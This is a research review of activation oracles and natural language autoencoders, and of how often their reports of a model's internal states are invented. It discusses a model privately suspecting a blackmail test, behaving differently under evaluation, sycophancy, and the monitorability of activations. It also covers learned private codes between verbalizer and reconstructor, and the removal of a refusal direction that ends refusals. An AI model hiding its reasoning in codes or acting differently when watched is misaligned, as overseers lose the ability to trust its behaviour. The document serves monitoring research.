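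A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a few components from a long learned list. A person or a language model then labels each component by looking at the texts where it is most active. For the blackmail scenario, such a tool might list "fiction", "workplace email" and "manipulation". A verbalizer could turn the same components into the remark about a constructed scenario, adding a subject, a feeling and an accusation. Alternatively, the activation might already relate the components in that way, in which case the autoencoder's list would omit the relation. Sparse autoencoders can also miss a concept that is not on their list.

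*Activation Oracles*, Anthropic's summary of the research for a wider audience, argues that simpler tools are more likely to extract only what is already in a model's activations. An oracle trained to guess people's backgrounds could combine several facts and report that the target model thinks a user is Irish, when the target had not concluded this.

These tools differ in degree. A linear probe trained on nationality also adds up clues, so it could make the same mistake. The labels on a sparse autoencoder's components can also attribute too much, since someone may label a component "deception" when it responds to any mention of secrets. Still, a researcher can see exactly how a probe computes its score, while no comparable calculation shows which part of an activation led a verbalizer to produce a particular sentence.

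### What the tools cost

Training an oracle takes fairly little computing. Karvonen and colleagues trained one for Gemma-2-9B in about 12 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. An NLA takes much more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the second stage alone for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is about 48 times as much computing for a model three times the size.

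Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Probes and sparse autoencoders use almost no compute by comparison.

Describing activations takes a lot of compute, so researchers sample tokens, which affects what they find. To measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of only 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared less often in these descriptions than in the model's own writing. The researchers attribute this mainly to the sampling, since the model stated its suspicion in a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But sampling may not be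 the whole reason, because even the descriptions of tokens right beside those statements did not mention a test.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the computation needed by averaging the activations from up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well when the target model had made something up, because signs of the invention extended across the whole passage. It worked badly for a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of a reply, because the surrounding tokens diluted it.

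## How much of what these tools report is invented?

A natural language autoencoder usually gets the subject of a text right, but most of the names and details in its descriptions are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by running the Opus 4.6 version on ordinary texts, including the passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the claims against the texts and sorted them by specificity. The researchers call Haiku generally reliable as a judge, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

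The texts supported general claims more often than specific ones. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, give these shares for the Opus 4.6 tool:

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a Korean figure named Jungjong | 28% |
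| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

On average, a description with two claims of each kind would get between two and three of the six right.

Even the false claims usually have something to do with the text. The verbalizer that wrongly named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* still named a Korean historical record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often the claims made at the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers read descriptions mainly for themes and repeated points. This is sensible because neighbouring activations share a lot of information, whereas an invented name can change with every attempt. But checking for repetition won't catch a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time.

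### One description, claim by claim

Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's code to train an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and printed one of its descriptions in full. The passage recommends doing a set on a machine called the Pendulum Squat Pro and then a manual exercise for the outer thigh. It breaks off in the middle of a word, at "with a manual exer". Here is how the main claims in the description compare with the passage:

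| Claim in the description | What the passage contains | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text is about exercise | Advice on exercise | Supported |
| It describes resistance training equipment | A squat machine | Supported |
| It is marketing | A recommendation of a branded machine | Partly supported |
| The programme is for elderly or disabled people | No mention of either | Unsupported |
| It involves sitting down and exercising at home | No mention of either | Unsupported |
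| It combines exercises in one routine | Squats, then the outer thigh | Supported |
| It works the upper body as well as the lower | Two exercises for the legs | Contradicted |
| It has a sentence ending "requiring a lengthy exer" | A different sentence | Contradicted |
| It ends partway through a word, at "exer" | The same ending | Supported |
| The word will turn out to be "exercise" | Nothing after "exer" | A prediction, so not checkable |

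An error rate depends partly on how the judge divides sentences into claims. If the marketing claim counts as half right, the description scores 4.5 out of 9. If the judge also counts "elderly" and "disabled" as separate claims, and does the same for sitting and being at home, the same description scores 4.5 out of 11. Zhang and Turner told their judge to find only one or two claims per sentence, so a single claim can combine a true statement with several false ones.

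The false claims are all common in writing about exercise. The verbalizer could have recovered little more than "exercise equipment" and "exer" from the activation and filled in the rest from its general knowledge of such writing.

### Error rates during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though invented details should do little to help recover the activation.

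The problem seems to get worse in smaller models. Zhang and Turner found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reinforcement learning stage, though they used only a fifth as many documents as Anthropic. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated Anthropic's training on three small models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026).

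Lek and colleagues also examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had to quote evidence from the text whenever it called a claim supported or contradicted. Between 76% and 93% of the claims it assessed were unsupported or contradicted, and the smallest model had the highest rate. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6 because the texts and judges were different.

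The same descriptions were still very informative. A model given only the description could pick the real continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples helps to explain how. The source text gives the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but the description shows that the text is revealing someone's real name, and "Ellzell" has the right ending. That would be more than enough to choose between ten continuations.

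### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward overlooks some of the information in a description. An ordinary reconstructor has to give a single estimate, so it aims for the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose that there are four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Without a description, guessing (1, 0) gives squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. Now suppose a description reveals that the activation is horizontal, which leaves only (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The same guess gives errors of 0 and 4, which still average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better, because the lowest possible average error is

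2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is (0, 0) with or without the description. The verbalizer has ruled out half the possibilities and earned nothing for it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. It adds random noise to the real activation and gives the reconstructor the noisy version together with the description. If the noisy version is (0.55, 0.5), it is about as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0), so learning that the activation is horizontal is now a real help. The verbalizer's reward is

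R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ measures how strong the activation is relative to the noise. The integral adds up the estimate's errors at levels from mostly noise to mostly activation, so a description scores higher if it improves the estimate at any of these levels.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual reward | With Flow-NLA |
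| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text and were better written, but more than 60% of the assessed claims were unsupported even in the best case. It is unclear why Flow-NLA reduces invention, since its reward doesn't depend on whether claims match the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between their training runs make it hard to attribute the reduction to the new reward alone.

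*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, proposes a more direct remedy. Its author found that about 90% of the specific claims were unsupported, and added a fact-checking score to the reward. The score is the share of names and numbers in the description that also appear in the text, so a description that mentions "Jake" and "17" scores 0.5 if the text contains only "Jake". Over 800 training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE barely changed.

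A correct name can still appear in a false sentence, so this score can overstate how much of a description is true. Lek and colleagues also point out that using the source text for supervision would push descriptions away from what can be read from the activation alone. A verbalizer rewarded for repeating the text may learn to guess it better.

### Testing oracles where the text doesn't help

Activation oracles also invent things, and the question they are asked can make an invention harder to recognise. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it answered that people chose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. They found such answers harder to interpret than an NLA's mistakes, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

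In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Arya Jakkli and colleagues tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. They wanted tasks that an oracle could not solve by text inversion.

In one test, researchers gave the target model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle to predict each answer before the model had written anything. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, and "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. The researchers did not check whether the right number was also high on the oracle's list of candidates. The target may not have worked out the answer by that point, but then the oracle should have declined to answer instead of giving a number.

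Another test used 25 pairs of problems. One problem in each pair was complete, and the other lacked necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. Jakkli and colleagues found 54 neutral fragments in the model's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could follow either version. They gave the oracle activations from the same words for both versions, so only the model's internal state differed. The oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete, and it never identified what the incomplete problems lacked.

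In signal detection terms, the false-alarm rate was 59%, and the hit rate must have been within about two percentage points of that, because only one answer changed. Sensitivity was therefore close to zero. But this doesn't prove that the oracle overlooked a thought. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes these as problems in which the target model does not recognise the gap. If the target had not noticed that anything was missing, the oracle had no awareness of it to report, which excuses the misses more easily than the false alarms.

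Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why the model was about to change course in its reasoning, often at the word "Wait". About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that another model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited some of the earlier reasoning so that the model changed course for a different reason. In a check that 17 × 23 = 391, for example, they replaced an algebraic argument with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" came just before the activations it received. Whenever its answer changed correctly, the new answer repeated a nearby keyword.

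The oracles did better at detecting steering. The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" vector to the target model's activations, too little to noticeably change its writing. A model that read only the writing found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. Text inversion can't easily explain this, so oracles do sometimes get information that is in the activations but not in the text.

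### Bias or blindness?

The two teams disagree about sycophancy, which here means that a model changes its answer to suit the user. Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle a model's activations from reasoning that justified such an answer without mentioning the user's preference. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that the user had not influenced.

Bauer and colleagues attribute much of this kind of failure to a habit of answering "no". On their version of the task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But when they compared a random sycophantic example with a random ordinary one, the oracle leaned more towards "yes" for the sycophantic one 83% of the time. It could therefore distinguish the two fairly well despite its strong bias, but a researcher who counted only its stated answers would have concluded that it detected nothing.

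This cannot fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' result, because they used the same kind of comparison and got only 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Their test had 20 examples, though, so that figure is imprecise.

### Vague answers

In a separate check, Jakkli and colleagues questioned an oracle 77 times about reasoning in geometry, physics, logic and other subjects. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is unsure about its approach" fits nearly any difficult problem, so nothing in the model's reasoning could prove it false.

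Vagueness is a separate fault from invention, and it can make an oracle look more accurate than it is. Suppose an oracle gives 50 vague answers, 20 specific and correct ones, and 30 specific and wrong ones. Its error rate is 30% across all 100 answers but 60% across the 50 specific ones.

Pressing for detail does not help, because the oracles tended to respond with confident inventions. When asked about arranging plates in a circle, one began discussing the letters of "BANANA". Arranging those letters is a standard exercise in the same branch of mathematics, so the oracle had identified the topic but described a different problem.

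Bauer and colleagues suspect that the LatentQA training questions encourage both faults. Answering many of them requires facts about a long prompt that may not be recoverable from the activation, so the oracle learns to guess. To replace these questions, they have Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Asking what the model will try next, for instance, could reward an oracle for detecting a plan the model has not yet written down.

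They also trained the oracle on more of the target model's own reasoning, gave it activations from five layers, and inserted those activations more strongly.

| Measure (higher is better) | Original training | All changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score on their tests, where guessing scores 0 | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| Being specific, where guessing scores 0 | 0.076 | 0.205 |

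The new questions alone raised the overall score to 0.310, the largest gain from any one change. The 84.6% is an average over four tests, including the hidden-number task and one on whether the oracle can identify the subject of a problem, so it is not the share of the oracle's statements that are true. Bauer and colleagues also report that the new questions at first seemed to increase hallucination, probably because more specific answers gave the judge more to find wrong. They say the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

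Asking the same question several times and accepting only consistent answers can reduce false reports, but it leaves many questions unanswered. When the task was to name a secret word, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted a word only if at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but they could accept an answer for only 19.4% of the items. In 1,000 cases, that would mean about 183 correct answers, 11 wrong ones and 806 with no answer. The rule would not catch errors that recur on every attempt, such as those of an oracle that answered "10" to every sum.

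### Claims about the model's thinking

All these error rates depend on facts that somebody can check, and no comparable rate exists for claims about what a model believes, suspects or intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results cover only claims about the input text. Lek and colleagues' judge did not count claims about hidden computation. Zhang and Turner call claims "plausible" rather than "true" because they do not know what the target model was computing. In the oracle tests, which come closer to the model's thinking, the researchers knew the answer to a sum or the missing fact in a problem, but had to assume that the model represented it.

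We also can't use the accuracy of claims about text to estimate the accuracy of claims about thinking. Claims about thinking might be less accurate, since nobody has correct answers to train a verbalizer on. They might also be more accurate, because a claim can be false of the text but true of the activation. For example, a model reading about Korean historical records could well represent the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the most famous of them, even if the text never names it. If a verbalizer then claimed that the text named the chronicle, the judge would mark the claim wrong, even though the verbalizer had correctly detected the chronicle in the activation.

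In the description from the blackmail test, the scenario is "constructed" and "designed to manipulate me". We can't use the 64% accuracy rate for themes to judge "constructed", or the 24% rate for details to judge the manipulation, because both rates come from checking descriptions against passages of text, and no passage records whether Opus 4.6 suspected anything.

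## Where do the reported thoughts come from, if not from the model being read?

If the remark about a scenario "designed to manipulate me" did not come from Opus 4.6, it must have another source. A verbalizer can recover the text that the target model was reading and draw its own conclusions from it. It can also add facts from its own training, pick up a suggestion in the researcher's question, or describe a machine the way people usually describe each other.

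These sources are hard to detect because they often produce true statements. Suppose the target model's input is "My name is Ahmed Hassan" and the verbalizer's output is that the speaker is Egyptian. The verbalizer may have decoded the nationality from the activation, or it may have decoded only the name and inferred the nationality from it. If the target also represents the speaker as Egyptian, the output is correct in both cases.

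### Answering without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers need activations at all. The researchers used question sets from earlier research that ask for simple facts, such as a country's currency or the company that makes a product. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA answered from the target model's activations, while an ordinary copy of the same model answered from the text the target had read. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

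| Method | Average score, Llama 3 | Average score, Ministral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained verbalizer, reading activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, reading one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model, reading only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On Llama 3, the trained verbalizer did better than the text-only model on questions about athletes and worse on questions linking foods with countries, which the averages don't show. Patchscopes did worst, even though the researchers inserted the activation at every layer in turn and counted the answer as correct if any attempt was right. Its Llama 3 average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the same runs were done in a different order, so small differences in its scores mean little.

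The trained verbalizer may have used the activations, but we can't tell from these questions whether it did. Similarly, an exam on a book is a poor test of whether people have read it if those who never opened it score just as well.

A verbalizer that receives only activations could still answer from the text if it can recover the text from them. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations. With the activations of every token, it rebuilt the text almost word for word, and an ordinary Llama 3 that read only the rebuilt text again averaged 0.64. With a single token's activation, it tended to keep the structure of the original but often lost the key words. Recovering the exact text should therefore be harder for an NLA, which usually reads one activation at a time.

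### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had learned, so that they could separate its knowledge from the verbalizer's. They invented people, gave each a country of origin and favourites such as a food and a sport, and trained the target on their biographies. The target then read a text that named one of these people, and the verbalizer, which had not seen the biographies, had to answer questions about that person.

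The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. Karvonen and colleagues, who built their own copy of the shuffled version, give the example of Ahmed Hassan, who might be an Egyptian who likes koshari before the shuffle and an Italian who likes jollof rice after it.

| Version | What the target learned | Verbalizer right about the country | Text-only model right about the country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
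| Original | Facts that fit the person's name | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | The same facts, reassigned at random | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy | Invented names with invented facts | 0% | 0% |

The 72% is weak evidence of mind-reading because the names were a clue to the answers. When the verbalizer read activations from a target trained on shuffled facts, where the names no longer helped, its answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned. For someone like Ahmed Hassan, it would tend to report Egypt even though the target had learned Italy.

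The verbalizer scored zero for all six attributes on the fantasy version, but it had never seen the invented words, so it might have received relevant information and been unable to express it. The shuffled version is stronger evidence because all its answers are ordinary words.

Li and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They trained the verbalizer on the fantasy biographies and used an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on them as the target. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but this one was right between 12% of the time (for country) and 45% of the time (for food). Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these successes, especially at the lower end, could be due to chance. But whether the correct answers came from the verbalizer's own training or from chance, they did not come from the target.

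### Topics that Chinese models censor

Arya Jakkli and colleagues met this problem while investigating Qwen3, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss some politically sensitive subjects or gives false answers about them, although it encodes the facts. They hoped an activation oracle could reveal the facts missing from its answers. They tried three prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

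The oracle always distinguished these subjects from harmless ones. But its developers had built it from Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts as the target. When asked what the target was hiding, an ordinary copy of Qwen3 that read only the conversation usually did about as well as the oracle, and it gave more detail about the Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

The oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that training it to answer many kinds of questions, including some about hidden information, had weakened its censorship. If so, some of what looked like the target's hidden knowledge was the oracle's own, which its training had made it more likely to reveal. Three prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a true statement about a hidden fact doesn't prove that the oracle read the fact from the target, even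 if the target knew it.

### What the target does contribute

Verbalizers get some of their information from the target model. On their copy of the shuffled PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An open model without the oracle training scored about 5%. The names gave no useful clue, so some of the information must have come from the target. Even 35% is low, but the open targets' own knowledge was fragile. They answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%.

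*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for NLAs. Its researchers ran three copies of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, on the same text. The NLA's descriptions were different for each copy. Text inversion would have produced the same description each time, since the text was the same. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only when the activations contain secrets like these that are not in the input.

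However, a description can be useful without containing a secret. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about the writers of various texts, including the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the questions, it was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore gave Qwen3-8B something it did not use when it answered from the text. It is unclear whether the target had inferred the writer's native language or the verbalizer had inferred it from traces in the activations.

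Comparisons with text-only models also depend on how many activations the oracle receives. On a task about why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations it matched a model that had read the full text, and with 50 it did better. Early in the project, though, they trained a model on the same questions, giving it the preceding text instead of activations, and it did about as well as an oracle. They ran this test only once and do not consider it strong evidence.

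Li and colleagues' results have limits too, because the team used models with about eight billion parameters, far smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, and methods that predate NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer also starts as a copy of its target, so the two contain mostly the same information. Facts that come from the verbalizer rather than the target should therefore be wrong less often, but their source should be harder to recognise.

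### How the question affects the answer

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B a simple puzzle in which someone who wants a clean car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts. Jo then took activations from 16 of these, starting where the model wrote its recommendation, and asked an oracle about them in three ways.

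| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

The activations were the same each time. A researcher who asked only the first question would have concluded that the oracle could barely identify a recommendation the model was writing.

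The last question also gives the oracle two answers to choose from. To test the oracle's answer without relevant evidence, Jo asked the same question about activations from unrelated texts, including recipes and philosophy. It answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that a model processing a recipe was planning to recommend driving.

Knowing this default makes the opposite answer more informative. Just before the model stated its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, compared with 4 of 23 for the unrelated texts. It answered "walk" in five of the six cases where the model went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking was the model's first inclination and that longer reasoning sometimes overrode it.

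Nearby words may explain part of this. When "walk" but not "drive" appeared close to the activations, the oracle answered "walk" 12 times out of 13. But it also answered "walk" for five of the eight fragments that contained "drive" and not "walk", which would not be expected if it were simply recovering the text. Jo calls the results preliminary because they come from one model, one puzzle and a few dozen attempts.

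Researchers who know the right answers can test which wording of a question works best. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of their secret-keeping tasks, picked the better one using a separate set of prompts, and reported its results. This is a reasonable way to measure what an oracle can do. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested has no known answers to check the wording against, and may prefer the wording that produces the more interesting reply.

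The evaluation question in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* has the same form as Jo's last question. Swapping the order of the two options does not control for a general preference for answering "evaluation". The researchers could measure that preference by asking the same question about a recipe.

An NLA receives a fixed instruction to describe an activation rather than a question of this kind, so it has to write something even when the activation contains little worth reporting.

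### How language models rate minds

Verbalizers learned English mainly from human writing, which is full of people wanting, fearing and suspecting things. Anthropic's first stage of training also used summaries of what a model "must be 'thinking about'". If language models attribute minds too readily in general, they might also do so when describing activations.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, gave three small models an expanded version of the IDAQ, the questionnaire that includes items on cows' intentions and mountains' free will, with added questions about chatbots, humans and the model itself. Each model answered every question 100 times on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2023, 500 US residents had answered questions about the non-human categories.

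| Thing rated | Unaltered models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Nature, except animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |

The unaltered models rated technology, chatbots and nature almost exactly as people did, but rated animals much lower than people did. Many animals very probably do have minds, so the clearest error here is attributing too little mind to them.

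Kim and colleagues suspected that safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, had lowered the ratings. They subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed this "refusal direction", r, from every activation x:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The altered models stopped refusing harmful requests. They also gave everything higher ratings, though the small rise for humans could be due to chance. The refusal direction came from requests that had nothing to do with minds, so the higher ratings suggest that safety training affects much more than refusals.

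This test is indirect because the researchers altered finished models instead of training some without the safety stage. Removing the direction might also make a model more likely to agree with whatever it reads, and the altered models did express more belief in God and the supernatural. The ratings for humans barely changed, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they were already high.

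For the last alteration, the researchers steered the models by adding a direction that separates text in which a model claims to be conscious from text in which it denies it. They chose the strength partly by how much it raised a model's ratings of its own consciousness, so the high self-ratings are unsurprising. It is more revealing that the steered models barely distinguished machines from people, with ratings of 6.82 for technology and 7.11 for humans.

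Steering moved the models' answers to survey questions about religion and values closer to people's, which fits the claim in the paper's title that steering "restores human beliefs". But the models' ratings of chatbots and technology started close to people's and ended far above them.

The models' scores on tests of inferring what other people believe did not change significantly when the researchers removed the refusal direction. A model's readiness to say that something has a mind can therefore change while its skill at reasoning about human minds stays much the same. This resembles the distinction between bias and sensitivity, though these tests don't measure how well a model tells minds from machines.

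Kim and colleagues did not test verbalizers, and a model's questionnaire answers may not predict how it describes activations. If they do, training a model to talk differently about itself could also change how many thoughts a verbalizer built from it reports, even when the target stays the same. The verbalizer could report too few thoughts if the model was trained to deny having a mind, or too many if it was trained to claim one.

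### Models and moving shapes

Showing AI models the kinds of animation that psychologists have shown people would allow a more direct comparison with human overattribution, but there is very little evidence of this sort. *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used more than 300 tasks to test models that process images as well as text. The models did well at understanding intentions and worse at working out how a scene looks to someone else. These results provide little evidence about how often the models would see a hunt in darts that move at random.

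*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes the Woodward task, which psychologists devised for infants and which is better suited to detecting overattribution. Something moves towards one of two objects, and the objects then swap places. People expect an animate agent to go to the same object in its new position. They do not expect this of an inanimate thing, which they think is somewhat more likely to repeat its earlier path. A model that predicted that a plain block would go to the same object would be treating the block as if it had a goal.

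Heider and Simmel's film would be a poor test because descriptions of it are probably in models' training data. A model that called the large triangle a bully might only be repeating what people have written about the film. New displays of darts pointing at a disc would avoid this problem. Each dart moves independently of the disc, so any hunt a model reported would be a false alarm.

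## Does recovering the activation show that the description is true?

Training rewards a natural language autoencoder for recovering the activation, not for describing it truthfully. A false description can still lead to the right activation if it is false in a consistent way, so a good recovery does not prove that the description is true.

Imagine a target model with only three activations: (1, 0, 0) for a text about dogs, (0, 1, 0) for a recipe and (0, 0, 1) for a text about law. Three verbalizers describe them as follows:

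| Text | Honest verbalizer | Coded verbalizer | Vague verbalizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs | "dogs" | "whales" | "some text" |
| Recipe | "recipes" | "trains" | "some text" |
| Law | "law" | "opera" | "some text" |
| True descriptions | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| FVE | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coded verbalizer's reconstructor receives "whales" only when the activation is (1, 0, 0), so it learns to turn "whales" into (1, 0, 0). It learns the other two words in the same way. Its estimates are exact, so the loss is 0 and the FVE is 1, although every description is false. The vague verbalizer's descriptions are all true, but its reconstructor can only guess the average of the three activations, so the FVE is 0.

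The FVE therefore depends on whether different activations get different descriptions in a pattern the reconstructor can learn. The words keep their ordinary meanings only if something else in the training preserves them. In Anthropic's method, the first training texts and the penalty for unusual wording are meant to do this.

### Codes that developed in training

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes like this in small models trained on simple made-up stories. Each story fills a template with five random details: a name, a place, an object, an activity and something the character finds. Dingeto took the activation after the first three details and before the last two.

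In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and would later paint and find a shell. The activation recovered from this description scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed the details in the description one at a time to find out which ones the reconstructor used.

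| Detail in the description | True? | Fall in the score when changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Paint | No | 0.14 |
| Shell | No | 0.00 |

The recovery depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" is especially odd, because the story had not yet mentioned an activity and the activation could not contain one. The word must have given the reconstructor some other information.

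All five pairs that Dingeto trained in the standard way developed codes. A separately trained reconstructor relied much less on the coded words but still used the true ones, which suggests that each code was private to its pair. The models were tiny, though, and their verbalizers filled in all five details every time, which left some words free to carry a code. An NLA that writes freely about ordinary text may behave differently.

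### Praise for Carthage

The Qwen2.5-7B tool that described the squat machine came from a project on how much an NLA depends on its first training texts. The researchers asked Claude to write altered versions of the usual summaries, then trained NLAs on them.

In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line inspired by the Roman senator Cato. The researchers chose it because Qwen is very unlikely to hold this view. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps.

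In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage. By the end only 2 in 1,000 did, including one that referred to Carthage College, and they showed no love of Carthage.

The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions, since the words about Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor. A sentence that appears in every description is as useless to the reconstructor as "some text" in the toy example.

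If Claude's summaries taught a verbalizer to attribute suspicion to the target model on every text, further training would probably remove the habit. But it might not remove a habit of attributing suspicion only when a text looks like a test, because the word "suspicious" would help the reconstructor recognise such texts whether or not the target model suspected anything.

### An NLA that started with falsehoods

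The researchers also told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related to them but false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. But it correctly gave "wheat" as the last word, and it nearly always got the ending right in its other summaries.

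After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in both NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

| Measure | Normal summaries | False summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started with falsehoods almost caught up with the other NLA on FVE, but its final share of plausible claims was less than a tenth of the other's. Kevin Denamganaï, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, takes this as a sign that rewarding recovery of the activation does not eliminate false claims.

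The researchers who ran the experiment suggest two explanations. One is that a few true words, especially those about the end of the text, provide most of the information needed to recover the activation. As evidence, they trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the final token, and it still reached an FVE of 0.67.

The other is that the false claims vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn, as "whales" does with dogs. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model prompted to prefer a particular animal also favours particular numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the same preference.

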